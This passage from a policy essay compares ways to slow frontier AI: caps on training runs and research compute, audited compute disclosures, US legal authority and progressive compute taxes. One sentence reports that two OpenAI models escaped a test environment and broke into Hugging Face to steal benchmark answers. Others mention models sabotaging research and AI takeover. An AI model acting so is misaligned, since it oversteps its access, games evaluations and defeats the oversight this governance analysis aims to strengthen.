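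Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit stopped them from applying fully. A thief or a company that broke the agreement could then use several years of discoveries at once. A cap on FLOP has the same weakness if research continues. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit as a first standard that others could strengthen, and they argue that the unused discoveries do net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained.

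That seems right to me only for a limit with an independent judge, which Pachocki's proposal doesn't name.

### Conditions for lifting a cap

A temporary cap needs criteria for ending it. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments keep the cap until alignment research (the study of how to make AI reliably pursue intended goals) has a years-long record of solving its problems and experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough.

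Aguirre would let the international agency raise the limit once it judged this safe, based on evidence such as provable guarantees. No one can currently prove such guarantees for a large language model, so in practice this cap might last as long as MIRI's.

Pachocki's condition comes closest to giving engineers a target. Developers would name a concrete milestone in advance, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (having a second system read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour). He ties the limit to better auditing methods because he expects current ones to get worse as perplexity falls.

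Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, doubts that anyone knows, or will soon learn, how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. If he is right, a milestone would show that a tool works on the models it was tested on, but not whether it works on the next ones.

How a cap ends also matters. Suppose algorithms improved threefold a year for five years while a cap on FLOP stayed fixed. Each FLOP would accomplish 243 times as much as at the start, so even a modest increase in the limit would permit a very large jump in capability. An authority would have to raise the cap in small steps and test the models at each one, and any member that wanted to move faster would know exactly how much it could gain by leaving.

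## A limit on the share of compute spent on AI research

A cap on training runs leaves experiments largely unrestricted. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would restrict them by limiting the share of its compute that a company may spend on making AI more capable.

The proposals respond to Pacing the Frontier, an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By early August, 1,324 people had signed (Willison, 2026).

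The signatories want the option of a slowdown that binds every company, because a company that slows alone loses ground to its rivals. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a benchmark.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

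In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals it had put together in about a week. Under its main option, a company would spend at least 70% of its compute on running models for outside customers, at least 25% on safety research that it publishes, and at most 5% on capabilities research. Raising the customer share to 100% would amount to a pause, which the group suggests as a stopgap. It would eventually prefer to limit the risk each company creates, but thinks this needs more preparation.

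Serving customers can also contribute to research, so companies could not buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on customers' data. They would publish the results and code from the safety share by default, though auditors could approve exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. The group would start the safety minimum at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the system worked.

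Compute for safety research can come from serving customers or from capabilities research, and it is less obvious which should give it up. Gan (2026) compares the two sources in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, using an economic model of a single laboratory. Taking compute from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each one arrives but also prolongs exposure to the dangers of existing models and postpones better services.

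Gan's baseline results give only weak support for cutting research. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, safety work that takes compute only from customer use, and is concentrated early, lowers that chance to 51%. The best tested rule that also cuts research lowers it by less than one more percentage point. These percentages depend on assumed risks, so the comparison between the rules matters more than the exact figures.

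However, the baseline laboratory spends only half its compute on capabilities research. Research becomes the cheaper source once that share exceeds about 64%. Gan cites one company's 2026 accounts, which show at least 73% of compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that spending is for safety work or other internal uses, so the company's capabilities research share is closer to 64% than the 73% figure suggests.

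ptd (2026) makes a milder proposal in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. Companies would commit a quarter of their compute to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, AI that outperforms top human experts scores about 210, so the commitment would start very late, as ptd concedes.

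### Research by older models only

The AI Futures Project's alternative to minimum shares would let a company use an AI to conduct or assist AI research only if the company had finished training that AI at least nine months earlier.

The rule has little effect while AI contributes little to research, and its effect grows as AI contributes more. In Gan's scenario, AI research accelerates itself during an 18-month takeoff, and by the end the same compute produces research ten times as fast as at the start. If the speed rose by the same percentage each month, a model nine months behind would do research at about a third of the current model's pace (1/√10). People who doubt that AI will speed up research much therefore have little reason to oppose the rule. The rule also delays the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor's goals.

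A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post objected that it is hard to say when training ends, which is a serious problem when developers keep updating their models. The reader also feared that capabilities would build up without evidence of how the models behave in the real world. The group expects companies to release models publicly before using them for research, which would provide some of that evidence.

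Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate a cap on research compute as about as good as a rule on older models, or slightly better. Ideally they would use both, because the cap slows research immediately and the rule on older models has more effect later.

### Logging and publishing what every chip does

Either rule needs a reliable record of how a company uses its chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every way of slowing AI short of switching the chips off needs such a record, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. A week later, Dean and Larsen explained how companies could produce one.

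The company first logs every job, recording the chip-hours, type of chip, time and user. Entries for research jobs also include the code and datasets, and entries for customer jobs include the model, the number of tokens and whether the data later feeds into training. If an AI agent started the job, the entry identifies that agent. The company attaches inference transcripts unless it has promised a customer not to retain them.

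The company then converts the chip-hours to a common unit and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle.

It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks. With them come an estimated error rate, any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research. An independent auditor checks the disclosure. Once this works, companies or a government can set a cap and move compute to other uses. Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with an imaginary company:

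| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the data feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The top two rows count towards the cap, so the capabilities share falls from 66% to 20%. This leaves more than twice as much compute for customers, who might well buy it. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing, quoted by Gan, that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. But it also warned in the filing that leased infrastructure may turn out to suit new needs poorly.

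### How a 15% cap could buy a year

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

The AI Futures Project makes such estimates with its AI Futures Model. In the model, software progress depends on human or AI labour and on compute for experiments, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. For the August proposal, the group assumed that the minimum shares took effect once AI could fully automate software engineering. It also assumed that the published safety work would help capabilities as much as the 5% officially left for them. One important input, how much software progress responds to experiment compute, comes from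 a poll of AI researchers.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer. Cutting the research share from 66% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. Because the cap applies to a share, research compute then resumes growing as fast as the company's total, so the formula for a one-off cut applies. At fourfold annual growth, the delay is ln(4.4)/ln(4), or 1.07 years. At threefold growth, it is 1.35 years.

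This formula gives the time until research compute recovers, which is longer than the delay to a milestone that is already close. Gan's model can estimate the difference. It makes the pace of research proportional to the square root of research compute, which grows fourfold a year at a constant share. A milestone that was T₀ years away without the cap is T years away with it, where

2ᵀ − 1 = √4.4 × (2^T₀ − 1)

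| Time to the milestone without a cap | Delay from the cap |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 months |
| 18 months | 9 months |
| 3 years | 12 months |
| very distant | 13 months |

The cap therefore delays the intelligence explosion by about a year only if it is imposed some years beforehand. A government that waits until the explosion is six months away gets less than half that delay. An error in the exponent changes the delay less than one might expect. If progress responds less to compute, the cap slows it less, but growth in compute also makes up less of the lost progress. For distant milestones the two effects cancel exactly.

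Holding research compute constant would slow AI development far more than capping its share. In simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a company that cut research compute tenfold and then froze it took about six times as long (80% interval 3.5 to 8) to complete takeoff as one that froze it without a cut. A share cap lets research compute keep growing, so regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage to get a comparable slowdown.

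### How much compute new ideas need

All these estimates assume that research slows when compute is scarce. The main evidence against this assumption is Barnett's catalogue of 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or three of their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model for the original paper, including those trained only to test what a single component contributed. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips.

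Many important ideas took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 at 50% utilisation could perform in 22 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing some of them required a lot of hardware.

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fitted under a strict cap. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap of eight H100s.

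Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and later tests at larger scale often use more compute than the original work. The catalogue also excludes the secret methods of closed laboratories. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. Barnett projects that if compute requirements keep rising at the past rate, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and the median among innovations that use significant computation will need 10²⁴ FLOP. Caps at those levels might then slow progress.

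The catalogue is weaker evidence against a limit on a company's research share. Barnett tests whether each successful experiment fits under a cap. A frontier company limited to using 15% of its compute for research could still run any experiment on the list, but it could test fewer ideas at once. How much this matters depends on how many ideas fail for each one that works, and that number can't be found in published papers.

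Tadepalli thinks the number of experiments matters a great deal, because researchers can't find out which ideas work without compute to test them. Tadepalli concludes that this favours rules restricting research compute. With the exponents from Greenblatt's model, a 4.4-fold cut in research compute slows software progress by about half if labour stays the same. The slowdown would be larger if AI agents running on the same capped compute supplied the labour.

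### Can auditors tell safety research from capabilities research?

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find this very difficult. Companies know more about their work than any inspector does, and most research mixes the two. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

Dean and Larsen count work that serves both safety and capabilities as capabilities work. This protects the cap but discourages some valuable safety research. A safety project that might also improve the product would compete with the next model for the same 15% of compute, and a company under commercial pressure would probably drop it.

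The August proposal instead relies on companies publishing the research they do with their safety compute. The AI Futures Project argues that a company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay for all of it and share the benefits with every competitor. Auditors could check whether the company had published the work, and would not have to decide what kind of research it was.

The cost part of this argument fails when the minimum is binding. The company has to spend 25% of its compute on published research whatever it studies, so by choosing capabilities work it gives up only the safety work it could have done instead. Publication still removes much of the competitive advantage of capabilities work, but a company may benefit from its own discovery sooner than its rivals do, and it may want the whole field to advance. The deterrent is therefore weaker than the proposal suggests,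 and any capabilities work that companies did publish would also reach developers in other countries.

Publication can also make safety research less useful. A company won't want to run published experiments on its best production code, so researchers might study systems that differ from those in production. The AI Futures Project admits this and would let auditors approve more redactions, though each one makes the rule harder to check.

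### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They claim stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even under a binding cap. Lifland divides the auditor's task into checking that the visible chips do what the company reports and checking that no other chips are doing research for it. The August proposal suggests giving auditors the access of a trusted employee, interviewing potential whistleblowers, and eventually adding technical checks on the machines.

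A 6% error is large compared with a 15% cap. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, true capabilities research could reach 21%, two-fifths more than the rule allows. In the arithmetic above, the longest possible delay would fall from about 13 months to 10. The cap would still work, though less well. With the same error, a much stricter cap, such as the 5% in the August proposal, could allow more than twice the intended amount.

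Random samples should catch large-scale relabelling. Suppose a company has mislabelled a tenth of the compute in its non-capabilities projects, and the disclosure describes 30 of them, sampled in proportion to compute. The chance that all 30 are genuine is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If a fiftieth is mislabelled, the chance rises to 55%, but the company would also gain much less, and it would face a new sample every two weeks. The calculation assumes that a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from its description. It also doesn't cover chips missing from the log, so hidden or outside compute is probably the harder problem.

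A company could report wrong figures without deciding to lie. Dean and Larsen worry that staff might interpret unclear categories in the company's favour, and that groups inside a company might mislead its leaders. They want false disclosures to carry real penalties. Companies could start by including the figures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later move them to financial disclosures. Executives who might be liable for a wrong number would have a reason to check it themselves.

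### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts proposals for slowing AI into three types. Input limits reduce the resources that go into development. Safety gates require developers to meet a standard before they continue. Speed limits restrict how much progress developers can make at a time. Caps on research compute and on the FLOP in a training run are both input limits, while a limit on perplexity is closer to a speed limit. Leicht thinks lasting control requires all three types in sequence, and fears that politicians without a worked-out mechanism will use a crude one in an emergency, such as shutting down a laboratory.

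Leicht likes that input limits are easy to measure and agree on, but objects that they "seem fairly easy to game". A company could game a share limit without misreporting anything, by increasing its total compute instead of cutting research. Under a 15% cap, each additional research chip requires about 5.7 additional chips for other purposes. A rich company could buy them and sell the extra service at a loss. Google and Meta could do still more research if the rules let them count chips unrelated to frontier AI toward the total.

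A 15% cap on the share of compute spent on research would be hard for small research companies to meet. Z.ai put 95% of its compute into R&D in early 2025. Without buying chips, a company like that would have to cut its research compute to less than a sixth of what it was, and find customers for the rest or leave it idle. The same cap would hardly affect a company that mostly serves existing models. Exempting developers below some total amount of compute would fix much of this, but the exempt developers might then be the ones that grow fastest.

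### Would China catch up?

The usual objection to slowing only American companies is that Chinese ones would overtake them. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because they learn from American models and algorithms. MIRI estimated that they would need only about six months during an American pause. By either estimate, a domestic rule that delays American progress by a year could eliminate most or all of the lead.

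Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the lead in months is the wrong thing to protect. The United States has about nine times China's AI compute, so it could run about nine times as many AI workers even at equal capability. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That laboratory could therefore give up a good deal of research compute and still keep pace with the Chinese one.

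This argument supports a moderate cap better than a strict one. If both laboratories start with the same research share, a 3.5-fold compute advantage roughly offsets the cut from 66% to 20% in Dean and Larsen's example. A cut to 15% would outweigh that advantage and leave the American laboratory with about four-fifths of its rival's research compute. Parrack also considers that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, and that export controls might fail. Either would reduce the advantage further.

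The AI Futures Project and Parrack both argue that racing ahead gains little if China can steal a model soon after an American company trains it. They say slower American progress would give companies time to improve their security and leave Chinese developers with less to copy. This argument depends on companies using the time for security. Parrack adds that OpenAI has already lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might slow development less than critics expect.

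The AI Futures Project accepts that a purely domestic rule can gain only about a year of extra time. It would let AI development speed up again if China were about to take the lead.

### What US law permits without a new statute

The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. A reader disputes this in a comment beneath the post, arguing that agencies have only the powers Congress has given them and that no federal statute mentions compute shares or caps on capability. The reader considers two emergency laws, one of which is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that this act does not authorise peacetime tariffs, which makes another novel use look risky.

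The other is the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains its two main powers. The president can put government orders ahead of other customers', which happens routinely. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence, a power governments have barely used since the Korean War.

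During the Korean War, the government rationed copper and aluminium between military and civilian production, so some factories got less. An order to move compute from research to customers would somewhat resemble this rationing. The reader therefore overstates the problem in arguing that the Act exists to make factories produce more and that using it to hold back data centres would reverse its purpose. The government would still have to show that the order promoted national defence, and Rozenshtein notes that courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous wording.

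The Act may not be available for long. In September, Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that it would expire in December. President Trump had said existing law was enough to rein in AI, while experts warned that nobody had tested these powers on frontier models.

A new statute would be safer legally but could come too late. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that an agency with the power to compel audits might need an act of Congress. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that no agency has authority to license AI models and that Congress would have to grant it. The paper also recommends exempting a licensing scheme from the usual public consultation on new rules. The reader estimates that this consultation takes one to two years and the whole process, starting with a bill, four to six. Another reader replied that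 Congress passed laws within days after the attacks of September 2001 and during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Companies sometimes obey the government without a clear law. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes the president as already controlling the release of powerful models without explicit authority from Congress. But officials can easily see whether a company has released a model, while enforcing a research cap requires continuous access to its internal records. METR's access at Anthropic, which the AI Futures Project cites as a precedent, is voluntary. Readers of the proposal pointed out that a company could withdraw such access just when an audit threatened its next training run. Banks cannot shut out their examiners, who have a legal right of entry.

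## A progressive tax on training and research compute

Tax authorities already have legal powers to examine a company's records, which the auditors of a research cap would lack. A tax may also be easier to enact. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that the US Congress can pass tax bills by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate. The procedure excludes measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so a tax meant to stop training and raise little money might not qualify.

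### What people have proposed

A tax that rises with training or research compute has so far been proposed only in outline. Most American proposals would tax something else, such as AI companies' shares or data centres' electricity. Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals* covers a bill that would tax tokens.

Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) comes closest to designing such a tax. A company would pay nothing on R&D compute below a threshold. Above it, the tax rate would rise ever more steeply up to a hard annual cap on the company's R&D compute. A separate cap would limit individual training runs, and a company with an approved safety case would get a higher R&D cap. Calero wants the caps for dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as misalignment, and the tax for harms that grow smoothly as AI improves. The proposal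 doesn't specify the tax rates or the threshold.

In *Foreign Affairs*, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) has proposed a "risk tax" on AI laboratories. He argues in the CFR podcast episode *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals conflict. A tax eases the conflict more than a ban would, because a laboratory can continue any work worth paying the tax for.

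An entry for a hackathon on AI governance does include a formula. It would tax a developer whenever it trains a model with P parameters, raising the total data used on that model from D₀ to D₁ bytes:

tax = Φ(D₁) − Φ(D₀), where Φ(D) = max(γ × P × D − exemption, 0)

The rate γ depends on the type of data. The proposal sets it to charge $1 billion for a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, the proposal's figures for the original ChatGPT. That is about 200 times its estimate of the training cost. At the same rate, a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would owe 73 cents, even with no exemption. Because the formula subtracts the charge for earlier training, a developer can't save money by training one model in stages.

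The proposers call this a data tax, but it is close to a flat tax on compute. P × D is roughly proportional to training FLOP, so every FLOP above the exemption is taxed at about the same rate. The proposers considered steeper formulas but feared a breakthrough that halved the parameters a dangerous model needs. Under their formula, such a breakthrough would cut a $1 trillion charge to $500 billion, which is still prohibitive. Under an exponential formula, the charge might shrink a millionfold. This is a good argument against exponential rates but a weak one against moderately rising rates, since a charge that rose with the square of P would fall only to $250 billion.

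Measuring data also creates two problems that counting FLOP avoids. First, the 45 terabytes include text that OpenAI filtered out before training. Faivre and Cen put the training data of GPT-3, the model behind the proposers' figures, at about 240 billion unique tokens, or roughly one terabyte, so the tax bill would change about 45-fold depending on whether discarded text counts. Second, a dataset stays the same size even if a developer trains on it ten times.

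### Putting a price on catastrophe

The usual justification for such a tax comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that a tax on a harmful activity should equal the marginal harm to others. If a factory's next tonne of pollution does $50 of damage to its neighbours, the factory should pay $50, and it will then emit that tonne only if doing so is worth more than $50. For AI, the charge on a training run would be

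tax = catastrophe probability added by the run × cost of the catastrophe to others

Economists can at least try to estimate the cost of existential risk from AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. At $10 million each, the lives of some 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, before counting anyone abroad or in future generations.

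| Probability that the run adds | Tax on the run |
|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | $3.4 million |
| 1 in a million | $3.4 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion |

The correct tax depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Compared with the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024, the tax could be trivial or large enough to amount to a ban. Regulators can estimate the damage from pollution because it happens all the time, but they have no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened. Jones cites a large survey in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% or 10% for existential risk from AI, but the survey doesn't divide that risk among training runs. Jones's own estimate of how much society should spend to reduce the risk falls from 15.8% of GDP to 8.3% when he halves the assumed risk from 1% to 0.5%.

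The harm also depends on who uses the compute, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it. Calero notes that a FLOP of frontier research is not interchangeable with a FLOP at a startup. The first company to reach a new level of capability probably adds much more risk than the fifth. Under a fixed schedule, followers would keep paying tax on runs that no longer advance the frontier. The authority could avoid this by raising the threshold as the frontier moves, but better algorithms make small runs more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

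Developers may also disagree with the government about the risk. Gan cites a result by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles that taxes fall short when developers hold different beliefs about risk. One likely reason is that a Pigouvian tax charges a developer only for harm to others, on the assumption that the developer already considers the harm to itself. A developer that thinks catastrophe is impossible will ignore the harm to itself.

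Racing widens the gap between the costs a laboratory bears and the costs it imposes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that would all lose their businesses in a catastrophe. Each bears only a third of the loss that its speed makes more likely, and each improves its chance of a commercial prize by finishing early. The model again starts with a research share of one half and a 75% chance of catastrophe.

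One of Gan's scenarios has the same effect as a tax, although Gan does not model one. If each of the three laboratories had to count all the risk its research creates for the group, the research share would fall to 3.1% and the chance of catastrophe to 33%. A common rule that also removed the advantage of finishing first would reduce the chance to 6%. To match that rule, a tax would also have to charge laboratories for taking the prize from each other, or for the public's losses, which Gan leaves out. These figures, again from assumed inputs, suggest that a tax covering only the danger to other AI companies would be too low.

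### Albrecht's case for a subsidy

Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, applies Pigou's principle in the other direction, under which the government should subsidise an activity that benefits people who don't pay for it. Manufacturers learn to make better and cheaper chips as they produce more, which helps later buyers. AI may also resemble steam power or electricity, which led to inventions in other industries without the original producers capturing the value of those inventions. Albrecht doubts that anyone knows how to design the subsidy. He concedes that Nvidia may capture most of the learning itself, leaving no spillover to reward. He also distrusts spillover arguments in general because people can make them for almost anything.

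The correct tax is the marginal harm minus these benefits, so Albrecht's point weakens the case for taxing all compute. It is a weaker objection to a tax on frontier research. Albrecht counts it as a benefit when a discovery spreads from one laboratory to the rest of the industry, but that spread adds to the danger if it brings uncontrollable AI closer. With a high threshold, the hospitals, weather services and small companies that Albrecht wants to protect would mostly go untaxed, though they would wait longer for better models.

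Albrecht's main objection rests on a standard result in public finance, that governments should tax final consumption and not the inputs to production. A tax on computing raises the cost of everything made with it. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, also opposes such a tax, arguing that automation lowers prices and eventually creates jobs, so governments should help workers adapt and not slow AI. However, the result about inputs concerns how to raise revenue with the least economic loss, and doesn't rule out taxing an input whose use harms others.

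*Compute Tax* (2026), a reply on the Bayesian Investor blog, accepts that the tax is inefficient but argues that governments will soon need to judge policies mainly by whether they avoid ruin. The ruin in question is a government debt crisis after AI suddenly replaces many workers, and the post argues that the tax should be temporary. The same reasoning applies with more force to human extinction.

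### Why the rate has to rise

A flat tax makes compute dearer once, but a rising rate can slow its growth. To illustrate this, suppose a developer spends its whole training budget B on one run a year, and the budget grows fourfold annually. If a FLOP costs p, the developer can afford C = B/p. A flat 100% tax doubles the price, so

C = B ÷ 2p

The run is half as large, but it still grows fourfold a year, and the tax causes a one-off delay of six months.

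Now let the price per FLOP rise in proportion to the size of the run, so that each FLOP costs kC. The whole run costs kC², which gives

C = √(B ÷ k)

If budgets grow fourfold each year and the price per unit of compute rises with a run's total compute C to the power a, runs grow by a factor of 4^(1/(1+a)) each year. That factor is 4 for a flat tax, 2 when a is 1, and about 1.6 when a is 2. Growth stops only if the price rises infinitely steeply, which is a hard cap.

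In practice the developer also has to pay for the chips, so the slowdown would set in gradually. In the table, the chip price is constant and the tax rate is 100% on a run of size 1, 200% on a run of size 2, and so on.

| Year | Run with no tax | Run with a flat 100% tax | Run with a rising tax | Rising tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 2.4 | 240% |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 5.2 | 520% |
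| 3 | 128 | 64 | 10.8 | 1,080% |

The illustration assumes that the developer doesn't split the run or otherwise avoid the tax, and that its budget grows fourfold regardless of the tax. The last assumption is the least realistic, because by year 3 the tax takes 92% of the budget. A real company would probably cut its budget, which would slow training further but reduce tax revenue. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* describes this as a general conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, and one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI.

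The tax's effect also depends on whether it is set in dollars per FLOP or as a percentage of chip prices. If chips got 30% cheaper per FLOP each year, a percentage tax would let training runs grow about 2.4-fold a year in the long run, while a per-FLOP tax would still hold growth near twofold.

### When dearer compute makes AI safer

Developers also use compute for safety work, so a tax could make them cut corners. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model to find out when this happens. Their main analysis has two developers racing to build a new AI system. Each buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety:

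performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its safety is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so a safety of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. In the basic version, a disaster caused by either developer cancels the prize and imposes a loss on both. The parameter θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

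When the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β. Multiplying both kinds of compute by c multiplies safety by c^(α − θβ), so cutting both increases safety only when θβ > α. Suppose α and β are both one half, and a higher price makes each developer halve both kinds of compute. If θ is 2, a developer's chance of avoiding disaster rises from 80% to 85%, because the weaker system is much easier to make safe. If θ is one half, the chance falls from 80% to 77%, because the lost safety work matters more.

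Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer at many chosen values but did not prove them, and their model assumes a single race with a fixed set of developers. Taxing only capabilities research would probably reduce the danger of the low-θ case, because safety compute would stay untaxed, but officials would then have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research.

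Their results on subsidies raise another problem for progressive rates. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rival can no longer compete and the winner can take more care. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely. When θ is fairly high, they find it better to subsidise the more productive developer than to help the other catch up, since close rivals take less care over safety. A progressive tax does roughly the opposite, because it charges the leader most and so narrows its lead. The tax may therefore lose some of its benefit in the conditions where more expensive compute improves safety. Calero similarly worries that company-level caps would restrict the leaders while their followers caught up.

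### How companies would avoid a rising rate

A tax rate that rises with the size of a training run gives developers a reason to split runs. If the tax grows with the square of a run's size, dividing the run into n equal parts divides the total tax by n, whereas splitting saves nothing under a flat tax. The parts are useful only if the developer can combine them, for example by training one model in stages or by merging separately trained copies. The hackathon formula removes the saving from training in stages because it taxes a model's accumulated training. Distillation would still get around it unless the authority also counted the teacher model's compute, as Aguirre proposes for his cap.

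Splitting a company reduces the tax in the same way. Under the earlier example of a banded tax, a company that uses 12 million chip-hours would owe $19 million. Two companies using 6 million each would owe $10 million between them, and twelve using a million each would owe nothing. Calero accepts that the authority would have to treat related companies as one when adding up compute, as tax law already does for some purposes. Independent companies that share results would be harder to deal with. Calero would count any compute or purchased AI service that a company controls if the output benefits its R&D.

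Companies could also move work to other countries. Albrecht expects an American tax to push training to Canada or the Gulf states. *Compute Tax* replies that data centres take years to move and that long-distance connection delays limit where they can go. But connection delays matter mostly for serving customers. A training run can happen far from any user, and a company may be able to rent existing chips abroad, so training is probably the easiest work to move. Taxing a company on its worldwide compute would help, provided the company itself stayed.

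Any tax favours companies that can afford it. Google can pay for research from its advertising business, while a smaller developer with an equally valuable experiment may have to drop it. Calero concedes that the companies willing to pay most may also be the most dangerous, especially if AI is speeding up its own development. As research becomes more productive, companies will pay more for compute and the tax will slow them less. Calero sees some benefit in this, because progress would arrive gradually, whereas a cap would hold it back and then release it all at once.

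A rising rate also increases the reward for efficient algorithms. Halving the compute needed for a model halves its cost if the price per FLOP is constant, but cuts the cost to a quarter if the price rises in proportion to the size of the run. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which aims to make AI less wasteful, lists a tax on each company's FLOP as one way to encourage efficiency. For a government trying to slow AI down, however, efficiency gains weaken the tax, and the better algorithms will still exist after it ends.

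### Taxing each run or the yearly total

A tax on each training run is easier to administer because there are few large runs and they are hard to disguise. But it would have applied to only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2024. A developer could also use untaxed experiments to find algorithms that reduce its next tax bill, or train many models just below the level where the rate rises.

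A tax on a company's total R&D compute each year also covers experiments, and splitting a run no longer lowers the tax. The company can still lower it by spreading the work over more years. In the banded example, using the 12 million chip-hours over two years instead of one cuts the bill from $19 million to $10 million. This kind of avoidance suits the government because it slows the company down.

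A company can understate its yearly total by reporting research as inference. Calero suggests subtracting measured inference from all the compute a company owns and comparing the result with its declared R&D. This would catch a company that left research out of its accounts, but not one that had inflated its inference figure. Calero would count the FLOP used in all R&D, including failed runs, rather than spending or chip-hours, because those are easier to manipulate.

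The yearly total is still the better base for a tax meant to slow research. But a tax on the total alone would let a company put a whole year's R&D compute into one run, so Calero keeps the cap on individual runs. The cap also limits the gain from false reporting, because a very large run is harder to disguise as computing for customers than a thousand small experiments are.

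## The US bills to tax AI use

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would tax the use of finished models instead of training or research. Their sponsors mainly want to raise money for workers displaced by AI, and slowing AI is at most a secondary aim. The bills are still useful here because their drafters had to write a legal definition of what is taxed and rules for counting it, which the outline proposals for a training tax leave for later.

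### Casar's tax on tokens or revenue

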